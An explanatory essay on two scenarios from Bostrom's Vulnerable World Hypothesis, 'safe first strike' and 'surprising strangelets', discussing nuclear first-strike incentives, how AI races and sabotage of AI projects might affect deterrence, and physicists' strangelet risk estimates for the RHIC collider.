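# "Safe first strike" and "surprising strangelets": two scenarios from Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis

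## What do the two scenarios say, and how do they differ?

Nick Bostrom's philosophy paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) uses two imagined scenarios, "safe first strike" and "surprising strangelets", to illustrate a classification of ways a technology could ruin the civilization that developed it. "Safe first strike" is a variation on the Cold War in which a nuclear attack benefits whoever launches it. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment accidentally destroys the Earth. Bostrom treats the Cold War variation as a counterfactual, and he accepts that physicists have put the chance of the accident close to zero.

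Both scenarios belong to a larger argument, in which Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball stands for a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Others have been shades of gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise technology policy. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it, because they cannot un-invent things.

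Bostrom admits that the urn metaphor is crude, and he amends it. If the color of every ball came as a complete surprise, nobody could choose to develop safer technologies first, so he supposes that the balls also differ in texture, which gives some clue to their color. He also replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors all reaching in at once. Both amendments matter here because "safe first strike" requires rivals and "surprising strangelets" requires a ball whose texture gives no useful warning.

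The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, it is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

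The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited. The world has no dependable way of solving global coordination problems, least of all where countries see their vital security at stake.
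- Motives vary widely. Many people and states pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of an authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers a lack of control within states. Even well-run states do not prevent every murder, and that failure would matter far more if a murderer could destroy a city.

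Bostrom counts an event as "devastation" if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. As a share of the population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom sets the threshold well below human extinction because he wants to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, such as intensive surveillance or much stronger global governance. A catastrophe that most people survived might be enough. A nuclear war could cross the threshold and leave billions alive, whereas the strangelet accident would kill everyone.

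### "Safe first strike" and the Type-2a vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In "easy nukes", his example of Type-1, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from things as common as glass, metal and a battery, so the few people who want mass destruction can cause it. In "worse global warming", his example of Type-2b, the climate is so sensitive to greenhouse gases that many small, individually profitable acts add up to a catastrophe.

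"Safe first strike" keeps nuclear weapons as hard to build as they really are, so only large, advanced states have them, but it changes the reward for using them. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, meaning that they could retaliate with nuclear weapons after a surprise attack. Many strategists credit this with keeping the Cold War stable. Bostrom imagines that somewhat different technical facts, such as missile submarines being easy to track, had prevented either side from securing that ability. Whichever side struck first would then have survived relatively unscathed, or at least believed that it would, and the other would have been destroyed. In a crisis, each government would have had reason to attack simply because it feared that the other was about to. The scenario strengthens an incentive that already existed. Bostrom and his co-author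 Matthew van der Merwe explain in Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* (2021) that the real superpowers faced some pressure of this kind, though not strong pressure.

Bostrom defines a Type-2a vulnerability as one in which powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to do so. The nuclear powers have had that ability for decades, and their arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. The incentive matters because a handful of actors able to launch would not be very alarming if only one in a million would choose to. The danger comes from an incentive that works on people with ordinary motives, such as the wish not to be attacked first. Better policing at home would not reduce this danger, because the states themselves are the ones tempted to act. Friendlier relations between them would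 help a good deal, and Bostrom remarks that the scenario would be much less worrying if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

### The ignition worry and Castle Bravo

Bostrom introduces the Type-0 vulnerability with two calculations from the history of nuclear weapons. One concerned a frightening possibility and was correct, while the other was routine and turned out to be badly wrong.

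In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller pointed out to colleagues in the American bomb project that a nuclear explosion would create temperatures never before seen on Earth, which might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, and if that energy heated the neighboring air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that J. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry seriously enough to travel by train from Berkeley to consult the physicist Arthur Compton. The two men concluded that further experiments were needed to confirm that no such runaway reaction could happen. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, estimated that the probability was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule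 out ignition when they set off the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945.

Teller and two co-authors wrote up the argument for safety in a classified report the following year. A fusion fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy. The nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. Teller and his co-authors compared the two rates across a range of temperatures and found that the loss always exceeded the gain. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor", and it shrank as the temperature rose. They ended by asking for more work, since the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. Bostrom quotes that ending, though it dates from after the test. In the early 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built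 accelerator to measure the missing quantities and found that fusion was less likely than Teller and his co-authors had assumed.

The other episode is Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb test that the United States carried out in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954. Bostrom writes that the scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 8. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the prediction at 6 to 7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The wind also changed and carried the fallout over inhabited atolls, as Wellerstein (2014) describes in *Castle Bravo at 60*. The fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, according to Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) in *Castle Bravo*.

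Bostrom wrongly blames the miscalculation on lithium-7. The fuel contained two isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and he says the designers assumed that only lithium-6 would react, but lithium-7 contributed more of the energy. Wellerstein and several well-known histories give much the same explanation. In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) report that modern simulations at Los Alamos show only a small contribution from lithium-7, and that colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got similar results with their own codes. Physicists had not studied the relevant lithium-7 reaction in detail before the test, and their figure for how readily it occurs rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954, but this does not account for a doubled yield. Bates and Chadwick suspect other defects in the calculations, perhaps in the equations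 for how the bomb's materials behaved, and concede that the real reason may never be fully understood.

This correction only slightly weakens Bostrom's argument. He needs a case in which competent scientists trusted a calculation about something dangerous and the true value fell far outside their stated range, and Bravo still qualifies. An error that specialists cannot trace after seventy years is arguably a more troubling precedent than a neglected isotope. But Bravo is less similar to the ignition worry than it seems, because its designers wanted a best estimate, while Teller and his co-authors deliberately chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. A mistake in the ignition inputs was therefore more likely to fall on the safe side.

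### "Castle Bravissimo" and the coordination condition

Bostrom then imagines the errors reversed. If a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere, and this had been as easy to miss as whatever the Bravo designers missed, life on land would have ended in 1945. He calls this scenario "Castle Bravissimo" and uses it to introduce the Type-0 vulnerability, in which a technology carries a hidden risk that makes unintended devastation the default result of discovering it. Type-0 is in a sense the extreme case of Type-1, because it doesn't require even the few people who want destruction in "easy nukes". The disaster can happen when normally responsible people go ahead after an ordinary amount of checking.

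But "Castle Bravissimo" is an impure example, as Bostrom shows by varying the story. Suppose careful calculation had put the chance of ignition at 1 per cent, and it would have taken another ten years of study to find out for certain. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait those ten years. But they would also have feared that Germany was building a bomb, and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk of destroying the world. So they might have decided that the test was worth the risk.

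In that version, the catastrophe comes about because rivals are racing, though nobody wants it. The project's leaders know of the danger and have a strategic reason to proceed, so Bostrom classes the case as Type-2a, except that the harm is probabilistic. The leaders impose a risk externality, which is a danger that one actor's choice creates for everyone else. With the world population of 1945, a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected toll of more than 20 million people, most of them in countries with no say in the decision.

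Bostrom presents it as a guess that the project's leaders would have gone ahead. Compton remembered feeling the opposite. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* draws on his later account of the meeting with Oppenheimer, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his verdict: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to gamble with the end of mankind. In Germany, the armaments minister Albert Speer suggested that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, and Bostrom notes that this may have dampened Hitler's interest in the bomb. The Americans' actions are harder to reconcile with Compton's words, because they tested the bomb without the measurements that he and Oppenheimer had thought necessary. They tested it two months after Germany had surrendered, so fear of a German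 bomb cannot explain why they went through with the test, though it may explain why they started the project. However, they believed the risk to be far below 1 per cent.

Bostrom keeps such cases out of Type-0 by adding a coordination condition, which requires that the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been adequately coordinated. They must have mistakenly believed that the benefits exceeded the costs, not merely meant no harm.

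Some algebra makes the distinction clearer, though Bostrom doesn't use any. Let *B* be the benefit of the technology, *L* the loss if it devastates civilization, and *p* the probability that the actors assign to that loss. Coordinated actors go ahead if *B* > *pL*. An actor in a race also considers *R*, the harm it expects if a rival gets there first, so it goes ahead if *B* + *R* > *pL*. When *pL* is between *B* and *B* + *R*, racing actors take a risk that they would have refused if they had coordinated. The 1 per cent version of "Castle Bravissimo" is plausibly such a case. In a Type-0 case, *B* is greater than *pL*, so even coordinated actors go ahead, but the true probability of devastation is much higher than *p*.

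### Why strangelets make a cleaner case

"Surprising strangelets" is Bostrom's attempt at an example in which nobody is racing an enemy to build a machine that could win a war. A strangelet is a hypothetical small lump of matter made of up, down and strange quarks. In the scenario, a modern high-energy physics experiment starts a self-catalyzing process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter, destroying the planet. The physicists want knowledge and believe, based on an analysis, that the danger is negligible. If all the world's governments had met and seen the same analysis, they would probably have allowed the experiment.

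Bostrom concedes in a note that coordination problems also arise in "surprising strangelets", though to a lesser degree. The officials who fund science may care more than the public does about intellectual curiosity, and less about keeping risks low or producing practical benefits soon. Accelerators might then get more money than the public would choose to give them. Countries also compete for prestige, which may push up spending on high-energy physics in particular. In the terms used above, *R* is small in this case but not zero.

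Bostrom says that a Type-0 disaster must result from bad luck rather than a failure of coordination. "Surprising strangelets" fits this definition properly only if the bad luck is a hidden flaw in the analysis, so that disaster was likely all along. If the analysis were correct and disaster required a freak event, with odds of one in many millions, devastation could hardly be the technology's *default* result. Bostrom thinks a flaw is far more likely than a freak event in this case, and Castle Bravo is a precedent for such a flaw.

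The coordination condition also makes Type-0 an odd fit for the hypothesis, which is about devastation that becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the semi-anarchic default condition. Type-0 is the only one of Bostrom's four types whose definition does not mention that default condition. If fully coordinated actors would have run the experiment anyway, stronger global governance would not save them by itself. Bostrom allows that more caution might, but only if less cautious actors did not go ahead later with the same technology. Governance would matter then, to enforce the decision to hold back.

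| | Type-2a: "safe first strike" | Type-0: "surprising strangelets" |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A few powerful actors, usually states | Well-meaning scientists and their funders |
| What they know | That the act will do enormous harm, or might | That experts consider the risk negligible, which is a mistake |
| Why they proceed | They fear a rival or expect to gain | They expect the benefits to exceed the costs |
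| Would coordination have saved them? | Yes, if it held even where vital security was at stake | No, because they would have agreed to go ahead |

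## When does striking first become the safe choice, and could AI make it so?

Nuclear weapons can survive a surprise attack if the attacker cannot find them, cannot destroy them where they are, or is too slow to stop the defender from launching them. The Cold War superpowers relied on some mixture of these protections, and each of Bostrom's changes to Cold War technology removes one.

Bostrom first imagines that missile submarines are easy to track. Strategists valued the submarines because an attacker had almost no hope of sinking a whole fleet at once. In a note, he adds that strategists may have been wrong about the Soviet fleet. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when the US could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew where they were, at sea or in port. So this part of the scenario may once have been close to true of Soviet submarines. No attack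 followed, but the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

Bostrom then imagines more fragile nuclear weapons, which a nuclear explosion could destroy from much farther away. Hardened silos would give less protection, one warhead might destroy several missiles, and an attacker would need to know only roughly where a mobile launcher was. Silos were a problem even in reality, because a side with enough of them to guarantee it could retaliate could also threaten the other side with a first strike.

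Finally, Bostrom supposes that missile launches are very hard to detect. A state with vulnerable missiles can still deter an attack if it is ready to fire them while the enemy's missiles are in the air, a policy called launch on warning. Without warning, this policy fails and bombers on the ground have no time to take off. The United States briefly kept some bombers in the air at all times, but this was expensive and made accidental or unauthorized attacks more likely.

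A state that kept any one of these protections might still be able to retaliate. Without any of them, whoever strikes first wins, but only in the sense that the other side fares far worse. Fallout would still reach the attacker's allies and perhaps its own territory, and the world economy would collapse. There might also be a nuclear winter, which Cold War planners largely ignored. There is some historical evidence that the incentive to strike first matters. Before both superpowers had secure forces, American war planners were much more willing to strike the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis.

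Bostrom also describes a case in which states gain from nuclear aggression. New manufacturing or energy technology might make physical resources more valuable, or population growth might make farmland vital again. Some international relations scholars think that conquest has become less profitable in post-industrial economies and that this has helped keep the peace, though others disagree. A technology that reversed this trend would give states a reason to attack even if they felt safe.

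### Fear and temptation: an illustration

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much the two cases differ. Each of two rivals can strike or wait. If both wait, neither loses anything. A side loses 100 if its rival strikes first and 10 if it strikes first itself. If both try to strike first, each has an even chance of succeeding, so each loses 55 on average.

Let *q* be the probability that one side assigns to an attack by the other. Waiting is worth −100*q*, and striking is worth −10(1 − *q*) − 55*q*. Striking is better once *q* exceeds about 18 per cent. If the loss from striking first is *c* instead of 10, the threshold is 2*c*/(100 + *c*).

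| | Result of striking first | Expected result if both try | Striking is the better bet if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe first strike | −10 | −55 | the chance of an attack exceeds about 18 per cent |
| Secure retaliation | −90 | −95 | the chance of an attack exceeds about 95 per cent |
| Conquest pays | +5 | −47.5 | always |

In the "safe first strike" row, neither side wants a war. If each were sure the other would wait, both would wait and get the best result available. But a government that puts the chance of attack at 20 per cent does better to strike, and a rival that knows this has reason to raise its own estimate of the chance of attack. Bostrom cites the strategist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 analyzed this kind of mutual fear, in which each side is afraid partly because it knows the other is afraid. A war can then start even though neither side has anything to gain from it. An estimate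 of 18 per cent is not hard to reach in a bad crisis, and one such crisis in decades of rivalry could be enough to start a war.

When a government would gain more from conquest than from peace, it should strike even if it is certain that its rival is peaceful. If both governments are in this position, both attack and expect to lose 47.5, though both would have preferred peace to this outcome. Reassurance can end mutual fear, which is why Bostrom's comparison with Finland and Sweden is apt. But it doesn't remove the temptation to conquer unless the friendlier government also stops wanting what it could take.

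### Could AI find and destroy a nuclear arsenal?

In 2019 Bostrom thought the world was already moving toward the "safe first strike" scenario. Citing work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, he noted that advances in sensors, data processing, AI, drones and delivery systems threatened to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals.

According to a more recent AI Frontiers article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, AI would have to let an attacker prevent launch on warning and, at the same time, track and destroy every missile submarine and mobile launcher within minutes. Bostrom gives a similar list. The article describes such a strike as nearly impossible today because attackers do not know where all the targets are and lack missiles fast and precise enough to hit them.

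The political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, even if it far exceeds human ability. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right for a first strike to succeed. Nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions, so even a brilliant machine would have no good data for estimating its chance of success. Defenders can add decoys, move weapons at random and cut their command systems off from outside networks. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the great powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and submarines that hunt them. As a last resort, a state could smuggle nuclear devices into the attacker's country.

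The illustration supports Fearon's point about how reliable a strike would have to be. Suppose that striking first costs 10 if the attack works and 90 if it fails. An attack that works nine times in ten then has an expected cost of 18, and it is better than waiting only if the chance that the rival will strike exceeds about 31 per cent. If the attack is as likely to fail as to work, that chance must exceed about 67 per cent. A leader would not know which success rate applied. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

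Fearon's argument is strongest against a planned attack in peacetime. He thinks reciprocal fear in an intense crisis is the more likely danger, and he does not rule it out. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, go further and argue that worries about a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack.

On the numbers above, fear alone would rarely justify a planned attack on a rival with secure forces, because the threshold stays near 95 per cent. But a false alarm can push a government's estimate past that threshold in minutes. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that a state worried about its ability to retaliate might adopt launch on warning. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that as nuclear powers approached such hair-trigger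 alert, they would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. This seems the most credible way for AI to bring about something like "safe first strike", and it could happen even if AI never found a submarine, as long as a government believed it might.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in another chapter of the collection that includes Fearon's, also stresses the importance of what states believe about their rivals. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, because states cannot yet tell what their rivals have. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race might therefore be safer, provided that governments could observe one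 another's progress. Later, AI might help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret their actions.

This is a major proviso. Kreps accepts that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress while its rival hides. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous because it encourages cutting corners. Transparency also calms a rival only if what it reveals is reassuring. If it showed that one side was a few months from being able to disarm the other, the other side would have a reason to strike before then.

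### Attacking an AI project before it succeeds

A first strike could also target a rival's data centers instead of its missiles. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider what states would do if a rival were close to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. If the rival kept control of the system, it might develop weapons that let it dominate everyone else, and perhaps ways to locate submarines and mobile launchers. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Either way, other states would have reason to stop the project early.

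Strategists call such an attack preventive. A government considering one may face no immediate threat, but it expects to be helpless later. The attack in "safe first strike" is instead preemptive, because the government expects the enemy's missiles at any moment. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two precedents for preventive attack from the nuclear era. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

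Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this threat can keep the peace, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. States would begin with espionage and covert sabotage of a rival's training runs, and could move on to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers and finally wider hostilities. Knowing this, no state would expect to complete a bid for dominance. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states build data centers far from cities, avoid fortifying them, accept inspections and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

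Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the main objections:

- Iskander Rehman and colleagues doubted that the threat would deter. A state that gives up its AI project loses the project, and so does a state that has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a determined state, and would steer it away from the riskiest methods.
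- David Abecassis argued that AI systems might improve themselves to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years.
- Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM needs neither, because it works by preemption and not by retaliation.

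The last reply is a large concession. Under mutual assured destruction, a state can safely wait because it can still retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state that waits too long may find that its rival has already won. MAIM therefore relies on the incentive to strike first that secure retaliation was supposed to remove. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that this incentive comes from superintelligence itself and that MAIM only manages it. That is fair as long as the attacks stay small. However, they admit that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

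Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would attack hard enough to delay American development by at least six months, and if it attacked, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25 per cent. The remaining 75 per cent includes peaceful outcomes, but also those in which China attacks and the United States does not back down.

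If Fearon is right and superintelligence could not disarm a nuclear power, losing the race would not threaten such a state's survival. One of the two motives for sabotage would then be much weaker, though the other, fear that the rival might lose control of its own system, would remain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless, at least while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They add that this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, and recall that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

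### Launching an unsafe system to stay ahead

Bostrom's main suggestion about AI concerns a race between developers rather than an attack. In a note on "Castle Bravissimo", he imagines a leading developer that must choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. The harm is a risk externality, as in the 1 per cent version of "Castle Bravissimo". Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that officials in such a race might accept a chance of disaster above 10 per cent. By their account, Compton had set his limit for the atomic test at three in a million.

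Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this dilemma into a model with two competitors. Let *V* be the value of a working AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *π* the probability that it is safe and *D* the loss to each competitor if it is not. In the simplest version the winner takes everything:

- The leader, who deploys first, expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.
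- The follower expects −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a competitor compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however bad the disaster would be. A developer with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, and would wait until *V* exceeded (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the "suicide region". Competitors in this region deploy even though they expect to be worse off for it, and a larger *D* widens the region.

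In an invented example, the system has an even chance of being safe, *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. A racing developer deploys once the prize exceeds 2, while one without a rival waits until it exceeds 102. A planner who counted both competitors' losses would wait until it exceeded 202.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that holds back survives as long as its rival is also deterred. Only an attack causes the disaster, so the loss counts against attacking instead of canceling out, and a more destructive war needs a larger prize to justify it. In the AGI race, holding back does not protect a side from the leader's mistakes.

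The result depends heavily on the assumption that if you do not deploy, your rival will, right away and just as unsafely. If the rival instead deploys with probability *r*, the expected loss from waiting falls to *r*(1 − *π*)*D*, and the size of the disaster matters again. In the numerical example, the threshold rises from 2 to 12 if *r* is 90 per cent, and to 52 if it is 50 per cent. So the model resembles mutual fear more than it first appears to, because each competitor acts on its estimate of what the other will do. The assumption also explains why Tan disagrees with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which restraint can be stable if the expected disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. They model a choice made before the race begins, whereas Tan starts with the race under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given.

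Other assumptions in Tan's model affect the pressure to deploy first in different ways. Tan assumes that the second-place competitor gets nothing, which Fearon would dispute where that competitor has nuclear weapons. The basic model also assumes that both developers are equally careful. If each instead believes it is the more careful one, as Tan thinks the heads of several AI companies do, the pressure grows because each thinks deploying first would make the world safer. Bostrom's note describes this situation, and a developer could give in to the pressure with good intentions.

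Tan proposes two remedies. A regulator could make the leader post a large sum that it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the sum would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay, though smaller sums would help. Competitors could instead agree to share the prize, and in the numerical example the loser would need about 49.5 per cent of it. Inspections would calm the race while both sides were far from the goal, but near the end they could set off a sprint by showing the side that was behind that it was about to lose.

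### Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom's general answer to Type-2a vulnerabilities is effective global governance. Once that exists, he says, the solution to "safe first strike" is trivial, which is to forbid states to use the technology destructively. States could be required to dismantle all their nuclear weapons and accept inspections as intrusive as necessary, or a global institution could keep some weapons in case anyone cheated.

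Domestic surveillance, Bostrom's main remedy for "easy nukes", would not prevent a first strike, because here states themselves are tempted to attack. Bostrom thinks better surveillance could even make matters worse by strengthening states' power to tax, conscript and persuade their own people, which the bloodiest wars between states have depended on. Surveillance might help indirectly by making arms treaties easier to verify.

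"Trivial" applies only after the hard part is done. The superpowers lived for decades under a threat they both acknowledged, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. Disarmament would be harder still in "safe first strike", because a state that hid a few missiles while its rival disarmed would gain an enormous advantage. AI also complicates inspection. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors could not check one without exposing secrets about the other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines a possible way around this, using devices built into AI chips that might let a state prove its AI work does not threaten anyone's nuclear deterrent.

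Bostrom also notes that, for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, a single superpower could provide global governance if it were strong enough to impose its will in an emergency. But its rivals would see a state approaching that position as the kind of threat that Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to attack, so trying to end the danger of a first strike this way could provoke one.

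## Can a hidden catastrophe be ruled out in advance, and is AI such a case?

Protection against a hidden danger like the one in "surprising strangelets" depends on finding it before anyone switches the machine on. Global governance, Bostrom's remedy for "safe first strike", would not by itself reveal such a danger. Physicists looked for one at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York built to smash gold nuclei together. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the speculative dangers. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues saw no reason to delay starting the collider. They considered black holes and a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, but gave most attention to strangelets, because that danger was specific to collisions between heavy nuclei.

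### How a strangelet could convert the Earth

Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. Strange quarks are heavier and normally decay into the lighter kinds. But when quarks are packed tightly, the low-energy states fill up, and turning some of them into strange quarks can lower the total energy. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that the resulting "strange matter" might be more stable than ordinary nuclei even without great pressure. A nucleus would still not turn into strange matter by itself, because many of its quarks would have to change at once.

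A negatively charged strangelet would attract positively charged nuclei. Once it had come to rest in ordinary matter, it would absorb part of a nearby nucleus and release energy. This would make its charge positive, and it would stop attracting nuclei. But if strange matter is most stable with a negative charge, the strangelet would then capture electrons until it was negative again, and absorb another nucleus. It would grow exponentially, at least until the heat vaporized and drove away the surrounding material. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to this process. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would surround itself with electrons and behave like an unusually heavy nucleus.

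For a collider to be dangerous, four conditions would all have to hold:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk without outside pressure. Nobody has found any, and rough calculations make its stability unlikely but not impossible.
- Small strangelets last long enough to do harm, since a collision could make only small ones. Surface effects tend to make small lumps unstable.
- Collisions between heavy nuclei can produce such a strangelet. Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so the task is like making an ice cube in a furnace.
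- The most stable form has a negative charge. More than a third of its quarks would have to be strange, and the forces that favor this also tend to break strange matter apart.

Jaffe and colleagues estimated how likely the third condition was to be met. In experiments at lower energies, each extra proton or neutron in a clump cuts the yield to about a fiftieth, and they assumed that each added strange quark cuts it to a fifth. A small dangerous strangelet might have the mass of 20 protons and contain 22 strange quarks. Nearly every collision makes a clump of two particles, so the strangelet needs the mass of 18 more, and its yield is about 0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²², or one in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would then have about a 2 × 10⁻³⁵ chance of making one.

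### Evidence from the Moon

The theory might be wrong, so Jaffe and colleagues also looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally. Cosmic rays include iron nuclei, which can hit iron in the Moon's surface because the Moon has no atmosphere to stop them. About 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei have taken place there in 5 billion years, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

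This is less reassuring than it sounds. The figure of 10²⁸ is for the energies of an older, weaker accelerator at Brookhaven, and at RHIC's energies it falls to 2 × 10²². Nuclei as heavy as gold are also about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Finally, a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so any strangelet would fly off at high speed and might shatter as the lunar soil slowed it down. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. To allow for this, Jaffe and colleagues counted only one lunar collision in a million. Dividing RHIC's planned collisions by the number that remained gave upper limits on the risk:

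| Collisions on the Moon | Number in 5 billion years | Number counted | Upper limit on the risk over RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | No useful limit |

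Jaffe and colleagues favor the first row because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies. But they concede that some assumptions would void the lunar evidence completely. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz supposed that strangelets appear only in gold-gold collisions, only at RHIC's energies or above, and only at rest between the two beams. They relied instead on collisions in deep space. Any strangelets made there would end up in new stars and blow them up, so the observed rate of supernovas implied a risk below 2 in 100 million for RHIC. This limit also fails if strangelets live long enough to start consuming the Earth but decay before a star can form.

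Jaffe and colleagues call the first set of assumptions bizarre and the second highly contrived. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent, who set out to play devil's advocate, disagrees about the first. He points out that the lunar limits fail if only gold-gold collisions make many strangelets, whatever their speed, and adds that no limit comes from data alone. Showing that the risk is below 2 in a million requires about that much confidence in every assumption behind the figure.

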